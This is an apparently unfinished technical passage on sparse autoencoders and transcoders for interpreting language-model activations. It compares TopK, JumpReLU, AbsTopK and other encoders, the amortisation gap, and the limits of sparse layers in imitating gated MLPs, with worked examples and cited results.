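TopK keeps only the k largest activations on each token, so the researcher chooses L0 before training. It needs no sparsity penalty and so avoids the shrinkage that a penalty causes. The selected features receive gradients as if there were no threshold, but the others receive none on that token, so a feature that is never selected can stay inactive for good. A common remedy is an extra loss that trains these "dead" features to reconstruct the error left by the active ones.

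A disadvantage of TopK is that $K$ is the same for a comma as for a word with many associations. Another is that whether a feature is active depends on the pre-activations of other features. In the example above, the second feature was active with a pre-activation of 1.1, but it would have been off if the third and fourth had both been at 1.5. With ReLU or JumpReLU, we can tell whether an input activates a feature from that feature's encoder vector, bias and threshold alone.

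BatchTopK ranks the pre-activations of all tokens in a training batch together and keeps the largest, so the number of active features can vary between tokens. Suppose a batch contains our example token and another with pre-activations (0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and BatchTopK keeps an average of two features per token. The four largest values are 2.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.4, so the first token gets three active features and the second gets one.

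After training, a feature's activation on one token shouldn't depend on which other tokens are in the batch, so researchers replace the ranking with fixed thresholds. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of BatchTopK for cross-layer transcoders and found that this switch worsened reconstruction. The error was 26.98% of the variance during training and 29.04% on new text with fixed thresholds. They had set each feature's threshold by averaging its smallest surviving activation in each training batch, leaving out batches where the feature was inactive. This made the thresholds too high, especially for rare features, so only 289 features were active per token instead of the intended 360.

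### JumpReLU

JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold $\theta_h$:

$$z_h = \begin{cases} u_h & \text{if } u_h > \theta_h, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) trained such SAEs with an L0 penalty instead of an L1 penalty. The loss is $\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$, where $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of active features.

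The difficulty is training the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a slight change makes no difference to a feature whose pre-activation is 2.0 or 0.4, so the loss on a single token almost always has zero slope. But among millions of tokens, some pre-activations lie just above the threshold, and raising it slightly switches those off. The average loss therefore does have a slope:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_h} = \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_h\, d_h \cdot (y - \hat{y}) \,\big|\, u_h = \theta_h \big] - \lambda \Big)\, p_h(\theta_h).$$

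The density $p_h(\theta_h)$ measures how common pre-activations near the threshold are. The expectation inside the brackets is the average reduction in squared error from keeping one of these borderline activations, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for keeping it. If the reduction is smaller than $\lambda$, gradient descent raises the threshold.

Training estimates this slope using only tokens whose pre-activations fall within a narrow window of width $\varepsilon$ around the threshold. For those tokens, it assigns the activation a slope of $-\theta_h/\varepsilon$ with respect to the threshold, and the count of active features a slope of $-1/\varepsilon$. This method, called a straight-through estimator, changes only the gradients, and the output still uses the true jump. The encoder and decoder learn only from the reconstruction error, so the penalty doesn't push activations towards zero.

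The window's width affects both sparsity and accuracy. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which trained more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models, reports that a wide window biases the slope estimates and produces sparse but less accurate SAEs. With a very narrow window, the estimates are so noisy that the thresholds fail to train and the SAEs don't become sparse.

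Rajamanoharan and Lieberum's group compared JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs with about 131,000 features each, at three layers of Gemma 2 9B. At a given L0, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as accurately as TopK, often slightly more so, and consistently better than Gated. This held for MLP outputs and the other sites. Five people also rated 405 features and found the three kinds about equally interpretable. Gemma 2 has gated MLP layers, but these SAEs were trained only to reconstruct the layer's output, not to compute it from $x$.

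Zhuo and colleagues found a very different ranking in cross-layer transcoders. Their JumpReLU version had an error of 32.17% with 452 active features, and 41.2% of its features were dead. Ordinary TopK had an error of 27.64% with 360 active features. Their JumpReLU penalty faded as L0 approached the target, which explains why L0 stayed too high. It also differed from the tanh penalty that Ameisen's group had used for cross-layer transcoders, so the result may reflect this training recipe more than JumpReLU in general.

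### Must activations be positive?

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, showed that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK solve variants of the same problem. Given a pre-activation $u$, each finds the $z \geq 0$ that minimises $(z - u)^2$ plus a sparsity term. With an L1 penalty, the solution is $\mathrm{ReLU}(u - \lambda/2)$. With an L0 penalty, it is JumpReLU with threshold $\sqrt{\lambda}$, and with a limit of $K$ active features, it is TopK. For $u = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the L1 penalty shrinks the output to 1.8, while the L0 penalty leaves it at 2 because 2 is above the threshold of about 0.63.

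In all three cases, $z \geq 0$ is a separate condition that sparsity doesn't require. It is a disadvantage when a quantity can be positive or negative. Suppose a model stores the difference between male and female as $s\,d$, where $s$ is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". A feature with decoder vector $d$ and a non-negative activation can represent only positive $s$, so the dictionary needs another feature with decoder vector $-d$. L0 doesn't rise, since only one of the two is active at a time, but the pair takes up two dictionary entries and hides the fact that both describe one quantity.

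AbsTopK keeps the $K$ pre-activations with the largest absolute values, including their signs, so hidden units can be negative. For (2.0, 1.1, 0.4, −1.5) and $K = 2$, TopK returns (2.0, 1.1, 0, 0) and AbsTopK returns (2.0, 0, 0, −1.5). Zhu and colleagues trained AbsTopK SAEs on four models, including GPT-2 and Qwen3-4B, and found a feature that was positive on "man" and negative on "woman". AbsTopK usually reconstructed the activations more accurately than TopK and JumpReLU.

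On six tasks at two layers of each model, the AbsTopK SAEs did best in 40 of the 48 comparisons and tied in one. They did best in all eight comparisons on removing misleading associations from a classifier, such as the one between gender and profession.

AbsTopK's advantage over TopK in reconstruction may depend on how the SAEs are trained. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that AbsTopK was less accurate than TopK on Pythia-160M and on DINOv2, an image model, and suggests that differences in training procedure may be why. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adapts the gated encoder so that one feature can respond to both positive and negative evidence along a shared decoder direction.

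Signed features may also be harder to interpret. Each one needs separate explanations for its positive and negative activations, and AbsTopK does not require the two signs to represent opposite concepts. Training could assign unrelated concepts to the two signs, which would save a dictionary entry but make the feature polysemantic.

### Features that are active on many tokens

An SAE with a low average L0 can still have some features that are active on many tokens. In the Gemma 2 9B experiments, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had more features that were active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. These features made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or up to 78 features out of 131,000. In SAEs with an L0 below 100, 78 such features would account for about eight or more of the active features on an average token.

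Researchers weren't sure whether these "dense latents" were by-products of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They removed the subspace spanned by one SAE's dense latents from the model's activations, then trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of other latents, the new SAE still learned dense ones. The activations themselves therefore seem to contain quantities that matter on a large share of tokens.

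Many dense features also come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder and decoder vectors. Sun and colleagues compared each feature with every other feature, multiplying the cosine similarity of their encoder vectors by that of their decoder vectors, and used the highest product as the feature's score. A feature with an exact opposite scores $(-1)(-1) = 1$. Most dense features scored above 0.9, especially those active on more than 30% of tokens. We would expect such pairs if the SAE needs two non-negative features to represent each quantity that can be positive or negative.

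The group identified what some of the dense features do. Some tracked the token's distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text, which could be relevant to any prediction. In a late layer, 21 of them raised or lowered the probability of many next tokens with the same first letter. Another pair's activity closely tracked the model's uncertainty about the next token, and removing the pair made the model more confident.

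Other pairs seem to have no fixed meaning. In one text, a pair switched between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer, and in another, between healthcare and a press conference. The researchers strengthened one side or the other of such pairs and asked a language model which side the resulting text resembled. For 11 pairs, the answer was unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when they gave the model examples from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. For such pairs, a list of a feature's strongest activations across many texts would be misleading.

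Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features, and they suspect some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones. They studied the residual stream, so it's unclear how far the findings apply to MLP outputs. But if a quantity really is present on most tokens, removing its features with a stronger sparsity penalty would worsen the reconstruction without making the explanation more accurate.

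### One budget for all layers

In a cross-layer transcoder, TopK raises the question of how many features each layer should have. Ordinary TopK gives every layer the same number, although some layers are much harder to reconstruct than others. Cross-Layer TopK, the design that Zhuo's group proposed, instead pools the features of all layers for each token and keeps the $K$ with the highest scores. The score is

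$$s_i^{\ell} = \max(u_i^{\ell}, 0)\,\lVert d_i^{\ell} \rVert,$$

where $d_i^{\ell}$ again joins all of the feature's decoder vectors together, and its length serves the same purpose as in the tanh penalty.

Zhuo and colleagues trained the transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 36 gated MLP layers. Each layer had 32,768 features, and the total budget was 360 active features per token, or ten per layer on average. They started with a budget of 3,600 and lowered it over the first quarter of training.

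The replacement score in the table below is the share of influence on the model's prediction that an attribution graph traces back to the prompt along paths with no error nodes. Each score is an average over 100 prompts.

| Activation function | Active features per token | Reconstruction error | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 |
| BatchTopK across layers, fixed thresholds | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 |
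| TopK in each layer | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 |

Cross-Layer TopK reduced the average error by only about half a percentage point compared with ordinary TopK, but the effect differed between layers. With ordinary TopK, which used ten features in every layer, the error was above 40% in layers 15 to 19 and below 4% in the last layer. Cross-Layer TopK used about 14 features in layer 16 and fewer than one, on average, in the last layer. The error fell in the first 27 layers and rose in the last nine, by at most 2.2 points.

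A fixed total of active features also makes training faster, because the number of decoder vectors to add up for each token is known in advance. On 128 GPUs, using only the active features' decoder vectors cut the time per training step from 1.03 to 0.36 seconds.

Pooling the layers has its own drawback, because whether a feature in layer 3 is active depends partly on the pre-activations in layer 30. This isn't a problem when researchers run the original model first and calculate the features from its recorded activations. But if transcoders replaced all the MLP layers, the model would need the output of layer 3 before it could calculate the pre-activations in layer 30, so it would need a different rule for choosing the active features.

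Allowing more active features improves accuracy only slowly. Zhuo's group varied the average number of active features per layer, $k$, from 5 to 20 and found that the error was roughly proportional to $k^{-0.13}$. Doubling $k$ thus reduced the error by about 9%. If the same trend continued far beyond the tested range, halving the error would take about 200 times as many active features.

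## What can a linear encoder fail to detect?

All the activation functions above act on pre-activations from a single linear map. With ReLU or JumpReLU, a feature is therefore active exactly when one dot product exceeds a threshold.

Sparse coding, the older method that SAEs approximate, has no encoder. Given a dictionary of decoder vectors, it solves an optimisation problem for each vector $y$:

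$$z = \arg\min_{z \ge 0}\; \lVert y - D^{\top}z \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_h z_h.$$

A typical algorithm starts from $z = 0$, adjusts the activations to reduce the squared error, shrinks them towards zero, and repeats until they settle. This takes many steps per token. An SAE amortises this computation by training an encoder once to predict $z$ in a single step. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's prediction and the best sparse description of the same vector. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that this gap disappears only if the encoder is both expressive enough and trained well enough.

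### Two overlapping features

For example, two features might have the unit decoder vectors $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$, whose cosine is 0.8. If the encoder reuses these vectors, an input with only feature 1, at strength 1, has a dot product of 0.8 with feature 2's vector. A threshold high enough to ignore this also misses feature 2 when it is present alone at strength 0.5.

Separate encoder weights solve the problem. The vector $e_2 = (0, 5/3)$ is orthogonal to $d_1$ and has a dot product of 1 with $d_2$.

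| Features present | Pre-activation of feature 2 with $e_2 = d_2$ | With $e_2 = (0, 5/3)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at strength 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Feature 2 at strength 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1.3 | 0.5 |

The cost is that the new encoder vector is longer, so it amplifies noise by up to two-thirds.

If we add a third feature with $d_3 = (-0.96, -0.28)$ and allow at most two features at a time, always with positive strength, then every vector in the plane has exactly one correct description. We could find it by trying each pair of features, but a linear encoder can't find it in every case. To be right about feature 2 whenever feature 1 is present, the encoder needs $e_2 = (0, 5/3)$. The dot product of this vector with $d_3$ is −0.47. If feature 2 has strength 0.4 and feature 3 has strength 1, feature 2's pre-activation is $0.4 - 0.47 = -0.07$, and ReLU sets it to zero.

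No other choice of weights would fix this, because the vectors that contain feature 2 fill an angle of 196 degrees, from $d_1$ round to $d_3$, and a dot product with a threshold can only select a half-plane.

### The amortisation-gap theorem

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves a general version. It assumes that $N$ features share $M < N$ dimensions, that any combination of up to $K$ features can occur, with $K \geq 2$, and that sparse recovery is possible in principle. Sparse recovery requires $M$ to be at least about $K \log(N/K)$. It also requires the decoder vectors to satisfy the restricted isometry property, meaning that the decoder roughly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors, so two different sparse descriptions can't produce the same $y$. Under these conditions, an encoder made of one linear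 map and an activation function always has a nonzero amortisation gap.

The proof uses the same argument as the three-feature example. We first present each feature alone and write its $N$ pre-activations as a row of an $N \times N$ matrix. ReLU gives the right answer only if the diagonal entries equal the features' strengths and the off-diagonal entries are zero or negative. Next, we present the features in pairs. Since the encoder is linear, the pre-activations for a pair are the sum of two rows, and they give the right strengths only if the off-diagonal entries are exactly zero. The matrix is then diagonal and has rank $N$. But all the pre-activations are computed from a vector with $M$ coordinates, so the matrix's rank can't exceed $M$, which contradicts the fact that $M$ is smaller than $N$.

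The theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible combination, so it doesn't show how often or how badly an encoder fails on the combinations that occur in practice. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge earlier results showing that a one-step encoder that starts close to the true dictionary recovers the active features with high probability on typical data.

Succeeding on every combination of active concepts is much harder than succeeding on most. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, consider a million concepts with $K = 100$ active at once. Ignoring constant factors, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions, while a linear one that must work on every combination needs about 20,000. The linear requirement grows almost with the square of $K$. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that this bound is for a purely linear map and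 does not cover further nonlinear computation.

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, showed that for a typical combination of randomly oriented features, the number of dimensions required grows only in proportion to $K$, even if the encoder reuses the decoder vectors. By Vompa's formula, 3,100 dimensions are enough to read 20 active features out of a million with errors below 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, if there is no noise and no feature's strength exceeds 1. For 100 active features, 15,300 dimensions are enough. A linear encoder could therefore do well on most tokens in a model with a few thousand dimensions if only a few dozen features are active on each token. However, real features are not randomly oriented, and related ones may overlap much more.

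### Measuring the gap

O'Neill's group tested the encoders on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They scored each method by matching its features with the true ones and averaging the correlations, so a perfect score is 1. When they trained encoders directly on the true activations, a multi-layer encoder with 1,024 hidden units scored about 0.1 higher than a linear one. When they supplied the true dictionary, sparse coding, which optimises the activations for each input, did best. When they supplied neither, sparse coding recovered the activations over 10% better than the other methods. The multi-layer encoder's advantage over the linear one was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

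They then trained three methods on the residual stream at layer 9 of the smallest GPT-2, each with 16,896 features. For each method, GPT-4o wrote explanations of 500 features, and a second copy of GPT-4o used each explanation to predict which new examples would activate the feature. The F1 score combines the share of predicted activations that were correct with the share of real activations that the second copy predicted.

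| Method | Reconstruction error | L0 | Dead features | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with a linear encoder | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| SAE with a multi-layer encoder | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding, 100 steps | 0.070 | about 18.6 | none | about 0.6 |

The multi-layer encoder was more accurate while using fewer active features, and its features were much easier to explain. But the linear encoder used ReLU with an L1 penalty, so TopK or JumpReLU might close part of the gap. The explanations also relied on each feature's ten strongest activations. O'Neill and colleagues could not account for the size of the difference in F1.

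#### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that a better encoder may not help if the decoder vectors are wrong. They trained SAEs on artificial data that left out certain combinations of concepts, then tested them on those combinations. When they kept the trained decoder but replaced the encoder with per-input optimisation, recovery barely improved, because many of the decoder vectors pointed in the wrong directions. When they used the same optimisation with the true decoder vectors, accuracy on the new combinations stayed at about 0.97, even with 10,000 concepts.

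The encoder may still be partly at fault, since an SAE learns its encoder and dictionary together and a weak encoder may lead to a poor dictionary. In a test with 100 concepts, sparse coding learned a nearly perfect dictionary from 1,000 examples, while SAEs didn't match this however much data they were trained on. But with 5,000 concepts, sparse coding also failed to learn the right directions.

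The differences were smaller on language models. Barin-Pacela's group used each method's activations to classify text in eight datasets. For Gemma 2 2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8% accuracy, against 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for a classifier that used the model's activations directly. These datasets don't test new combinations of concepts, where the theory predicts sparse coding has the greatest advantage.

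*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) did find a benefit from replacing only the encoder. Its decoders had far fewer learned values than usual. On Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, replacing the trained encoders with per-input optimisation recovered much of the predictive performance they had lost. That test measured how well the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions, while Barin-Pacela's artificial data tested whether the features were the true ones. A better choice of activations can preserve the predictions better without bringing the features any closer to the true ones.

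### The shapes that an encoder can isolate

So far we have treated a concept as a direction that is present to some degree, but concepts could take other shapes. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines which shapes each kind of encoder can pick out. It defines a feature's receptive field as the set of vectors that activate the feature. A feature represents one concept alone only if its receptive field contains that concept's vectors and excludes the others.

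A ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active on a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose three concepts lie along one direction, at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the origin. A feature can isolate the third by being active only above 2.5, or the first by being active only below 1.5, but no single feature can isolate the second.

TopK features have more flexible receptive fields because whether each one activates depends on the other features' pre-activations. But if the biases are zero, doubling $y$ doubles every pre-activation and leaves their order unchanged, so TopK selects the same features. It can then separate concepts by angle but not by distance, so it can't separate these three. TopK also assumes that every concept needs the same number of features.

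Hindupur and colleagues tested both limits on artificial clusters of points. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU features reached an F1 score of 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but at most 0.5 on one that it couldn't. In 128 dimensions, the clusters varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 or 126 directions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $K$ exceeded the cluster's number of directions, while ReLU and JumpReLU used more features for clusters with more directions.

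The group also designed an encoder without either limit, called SpaDE. It replaces dot products with distances to learned points $w_h$:

$$z = \mathrm{Sparsemax}(u), \qquad u_h = -\lambda\,\lVert y - w_h \rVert^2.$$

Sparsemax returns the closest vector to $u$ whose coordinates are non-negative and add up to 1. Many of these coordinates are usually exactly zero. If the points are at 1, 2 and 3 on our line and $\lambda = 1$, the input 2 gives $z = (0, 1, 0)$, which isolates the middle concept. The input 2.25 gives $(0, 0.75, 0.25)$.

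SpaDE reached an F1 score of 1 on both two-dimensional clusters. On DINOv2, its best features matched single image classes more closely than the other SAEs' features did, but that test used only ten classes and 200 features. The experiments also concentrated on mutually exclusive concepts, which suit SpaDE because its activations always add up to 1. Apart from a fixed offset, its reconstructions are weighted averages of its decoder vectors, which *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes as treating concepts as points instead of directions. SpaDE seems less suitable for a token that combines several independent concepts, each with its own strength.

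### Encoders that work in several steps

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, kept concepts as directions but replaced the linear encoder with matching pursuit, an older sparse-coding algorithm. It builds the description one feature at a time:

1. Start with the whole vector as the remainder, $r = y$.
2. Choose the decoder vector $d_h$ with the largest dot product with $r$.
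3. Add $d_h \cdot r$ to feature $h$'s activation and subtract $(d_h \cdot r)\,d_h$ from the remainder.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

In the three-feature example, the linear encoder missed feature 2 at strength 0.4 beside feature 3 at strength 1. Matching pursuit first chooses feature 3, with activation 0.63. Feature 2 then has the largest dot product with the remainder, so the algorithm finds the right pair, but it gives feature 2 an activation of only 0.05 because it never corrects its first estimate. A variant called orthogonal matching pursuit recalculates all the chosen activations after each step and recovers 0.4 and 1 exactly.

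Costa's group tested the matching pursuit encoder on an artificial hierarchy of 20 concepts, in which three of the 11 parent concepts had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs aligned the children's decoder vectors with their parents'. Matching pursuit kept parents and children separate and preserved the similarities between siblings, unless the siblings were very similar. On four vision models, it also reconstructed activations more accurately than the other SAEs at the same sparsity.

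Its features overlapped more across the whole dictionary, but the ones it used together overlapped less. We would expect the smaller overlap, because the algorithm subtracts everything in a feature's direction after choosing it. Its disadvantage is needing a new round of dot products for every active feature.

Other designs adjust all the activations at each step. The encoder in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* repeats

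$$z^{(i)} = \mathrm{AbsTopK}\big(S z^{(i-1)} + E^{\top}(y - c)\big)$$

five times, starting from zero. The learned matrix $S$ lets each feature's estimate take account of the others, so it can correct for overlaps between them. Vompa's IHT-SAE works similarly with TopK. In both designs the number of steps doesn't depend on $K$.

### Does the model use what a stronger encoder finds?

According to O'Neill and colleagues, researchers kept the encoder simple partly because Bricken's group had worried that a more powerful one might extract features the transformer doesn't use. A neuron in a later MLP layer reads the residual stream with one dot product, or two if it is gated, so it may not be able to detect a feature that we can recover only through a many-step search.

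O'Neill and colleagues reply that a model's activations come from many rounds of attention and MLP computation, so there is no reason to expect that one linear step can decode them. Vompa adds that transformers can provably run iterative sparse-coding algorithms across their layers. This shows that transformers could use such features, but not that they do. The multi-layer encoder's high F1 scores don't show that they do either, since a feature can be easy to describe without affecting the model's output.

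Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found evidence for the concern in *SynthSAEBench*. They generated 768-dimensional vectors from 16,384 known features, with correlations and hierarchies among the features, and trained SAEs with 4,096 features on them. Matching pursuit improved reconstruction by exploiting accidental overlaps between the true features, without learning the features themselves. Matryoshka SAEs, which have a nested design, learned the best features but reconstructed the vectors poorly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that expressive encoders overfit easily, which may explain why the linear encoder has been so hard to beat despite its known limits.

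A stronger encoder would also make a transcoder harder to interpret. An encoder with its own hidden layer would be another network to explain. Circuit analysis uses the fixed weight $d_i \cdot e_j$ between features $i$ and $j$, which exists only if feature $j$ has a single encoder vector. If detecting feature $j$ takes several nonlinear steps, the influence of feature $i$ on it again depends on the rest of the input.

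## Can a layer with few active units imitate a GELU or gated layer?

Even a transcoder with a perfect encoder would have only a few active units on each token, while a GELU or gated layer uses almost all of its units. Oldfield and colleagues argue that designs with neuron-level sparsity, where only a few hidden units can be active at once, therefore rely on assumptions about the original layer's encoder and activation function. They say their own design, the Mixture of Decoders, avoids these assumptions.

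This doesn't mean that transcoders work only on certain layers. We can train a transcoder on any MLP layer, because training needs only recorded inputs and outputs. The assumptions concern the transcoder's own hidden units. Its output has the form

$$\hat{y} = c + \sum_h z_h(x)\, d_h, \qquad \text{with at most } K \text{ of the } z_h(x) \text{ nonzero.}$$

If we copied the hidden units of the smallest GPT-2 into this formula, all 3,072 would be nonzero on almost every token. A transcoder with $K = 32$ therefore has to learn different units.

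| Choice | Possible with few active units? |
|---|---|
| Imitating a layer that has GELU or gated units | Yes |
| GELU's curve above a threshold, zero below it | Yes |
| Gated units with a threshold | Yes |
| Negative activations | Yes |
| GELU, SiLU or gated units without a threshold | No |
| Keeping all the original hidden units | No |

A gated transcoder is therefore possible. Each feature would compute $\psi(g_h \cdot x)(e_h \cdot x)$ and output zero if the result were too small. But each feature would have two encoder vectors, and the effect of changing one dot product would depend on the value of the other. With SiLU as $\psi$, raising $e_h \cdot x$ by 1 raises the activation by 1.76 when $g_h \cdot x = 2$, but by only 0.31 when $g_h \cdot x = 0.5$. We would lose the single fixed weight between two features that makes transcoder circuits easy to analyse.

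### How a sparse layer responds to small changes

Sparsity also limits the transcoder's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the input. Take an input where no feature is exactly at its threshold. A small enough change in $x$ leaves the same set $A$ of features active, so the Jacobian is

$$\hat{J}(x) = \sum_{h \in A} d_h\, e_h^{\top}.$$

Each term is a rank-one matrix, so it can move the output only along $d_h$. A sum of $K$ such terms has rank at most $K$. With $K = 32$ and 768 output coordinates, a small change in the input can move the output in at most 32 independent directions, about 4% of the total. The original GELU layer's Jacobian has 3,072 terms, almost all with nonzero slopes, so its rank can be as high as 768.

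The same limit applies to the input. At least 736 independent directions of change in $x$ have no effect on $\hat{y}$. If a researcher changes $x$ slightly in a random direction, on average at most 4% of the change's squared length lies in the directions that affect $\hat{y}$.

A better encoder wouldn't remove this limit. With a gated or multi-layer encoder, the vector $e_h$ in the formula becomes the gradient of $z_h$, which can vary from input to input. But each active feature still contributes a rank-one matrix, because it writes along one fixed vector $d_h$.

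Oldfield and colleagues similarly write the gated encoder as a weighted sum of linear maps, each of rank at most one, with the gate values as the weights. An ordinary gated layer can use thousands of these maps on the same token, but a sparse one can use only a few.

The accuracy lost to this limit depends on the singular values of the original layer's Jacobian, which measure how strongly the layer responds to small changes in each of 768 independent directions. The best rank-32 matrix would capture only 4% of the Jacobian's squared size if all the singular values were equal, but 98% if they fell in the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The rank bound alone therefore doesn't show that a transcoder is bad at imitating the layer's response to small changes.

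#### The limit applies to one input at a time

Different inputs activate different features. A layer with 24,576 features and $K = 32$ has about $10^{105}$ possible active sets, so its outputs across many tokens can point in every direction, even though its response near any one token is restricted.

For example, suppose that the layer we want to imitate returns its input, $y = x$, in two dimensions, and that our transcoder uses TopK with $K = 1$. We give it 360 features, one for each degree of the circle, and each feature has its own vector of length 1 that serves as both its encoder and decoder vector. TopK selects the feature closest in direction to $x$, which is never more than half a degree away, so the error is at most 0.9% of the length of $x$.

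The transcoder's local response is much less accurate. If we move $x$ at right angles to the active feature's vector, $\hat{y}$ does not change until a different feature becomes active instead, and then it jumps. The true Jacobian has rank 2 while the transcoder's has rank 1, and half of the correct response is missing at every input.

Making up for a low $K$ can take a very large number of features. In the three-dimensional version of the example, reaching the same accuracy with $K = 1$ would take more than 52,000, because a sphere has many more directions to cover than a circle. A single linear map would reproduce the layer exactly in two or three dimensions.

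### Imitating a product with ReLU units

Gated layers create a further difficulty because each unit multiplies two values that both depend on the input. Let $u = e_h \cdot x$ and $v = g_h \cdot x$ be a gated unit's two dot products with the input. For simplicity, we leave out the activation function $\psi$, so the unit computes $uv$. A SwiGLU unit computes approximately this when $v$ is large and positive.

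ReLU units can't multiply two readings, but they can approximate the square of one reading, and we can write any product as a difference of squares:

$$uv = \frac{(u+v)^2 - (u-v)^2}{4}.$$

If $u$ and $v$ both lie between −1 and 1, then $u+v$ and $u-v$ lie between −2 and 2. We divide this range into $n$ equal parts, each $4/n$ wide, and replace the curve $s^2$ with a straight segment in each part. A segment that joins two points of this curve lies above it by at most a quarter of the squared width, or $4/n^2$. We therefore overestimate $(u+v)^2$ and $(u-v)^2$ by between 0 and $4/n^2$ each. Subtracting the second estimate from the first and dividing by 4 gives $uv$ with an error of at most $1/n^2$.

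With $n = 10$ the error is at most 0.01. For positive $s$, the approximation to $s^2$ is

$$0.4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s) + 0.8\,\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(s-0.4) + \mathrm{ReLU}(s-0.8) + \mathrm{ReLU}(s-1.2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(s-1.6)\big],$$

and five mirror-image units handle negative $s$. Each square thus takes ten ReLU units, and the product takes 20. If $u = v = 0.5$, for example, the approximation to $(u+v)^2$ is 1.04, so the layer returns 0.26 instead of 0.25.

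If $u$ and $v$ are spread evenly between −1 and 1, about 4.4 of the 20 are active at once on average, and never more than six. Even so, a transcoder with $K = 32$ would have room for only about seven products on each token, while a gated layer computes thousands. The transcoder would also use 20 dictionary features to do what the original layer does with one unit.

A better arrangement might use fewer units, but any ReLU layer needs at least seven to reach this accuracy. Along the line $u = v$ the product is $u^2$, and each ReLU unit can add only one bend to the layer's output. Six units would therefore give at most seven straight pieces, and the best seven-piece approximation to $u^2$ has an error slightly above 0.01.

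The calculation shows what it takes to reproduce a gated unit on every possible input, but a transcoder only needs to match the layer's total output on inputs that occur in text. If a gate is either closed or at roughly the same value whenever its unit matters, one ReLU feature could replace that unit. A single feature might also approximate the combined output of several gated units.

#### Does normalisation help?

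Normalisation before the MLP layer also makes the task easier. Lieberum and colleagues note that RMSNorm in Gemma 2 rescales every input vector to length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is its number of coordinates. The transcoder therefore never receives the same direction at two different lengths. Without normalisation, doubling $x$ would quadruple the product $uv$ but only double the output of a ReLU layer without biases.

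However, fixing the length removes only one of the input's $d$ dimensions. The readings $u$ and $v$ can still vary separately as the direction of $x$ changes, so the transcoder still has to approximate a curved function of both. The fixed length also limits their range only loosely. For $d = 768$ the length is 27.7, so an encoder vector of length 1 typically gives a reading of about 1 on a random input, but it can give one as large as 27.7. A wider range requires more units. If $u$ and $v$ ranged from −3 to 3, our construction would need 60 ReLU units to keep the error below 0.01.

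### Transcoders on Gemma models

The experiments that first favoured transcoders over SAEs used GPT-2 and Pythia, which have plain GELU layers. When Lieberum and colleagues trained transcoders on the gated layers of Gemma 2 2B, they found the opposite. At the same L0, the transcoders raised the model's loss more than SAEs trained on the MLP outputs did. The group suggests four possible explanations:

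- Transcoders may not work as well as SAEs on larger models or newer architectures, including gated layers.
- JumpReLU may improve SAEs more than it improves transcoders.
- There may be a mistake in this group's transcoder code or in the SAE code from the GPT-2 experiments.
- Other training details may matter. For example, the GPT-2 experiments used a low learning rate and no method for preventing dead features.

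The difficulty of imitating products is some evidence that gated layers are the cause. But GPT-2 and Gemma 2 also differ in size, training data and normalisation, and the two groups trained their sparse layers differently. To isolate the effect of gating, researchers could train transcoders and SAEs on two models that differ only in whether their MLP layers are gated.

The training methods may be an important part of the explanation. In the GPT-2 experiments, Dunefsky's group had tuned the learning rate on transcoders. Lieberum's group instead trained its transcoders with a method developed for SAEs, making only two changes. It didn't initialise the encoder as a copy of the decoder or subtract the decoder's bias from the input, because a transcoder's input and output are different kinds of vector. Each group got the better result from the type of layer it had developed its training method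 for. Apart from training, an SAE has the easier task on any MLP, gated or not.

#### Gemma Scope 2

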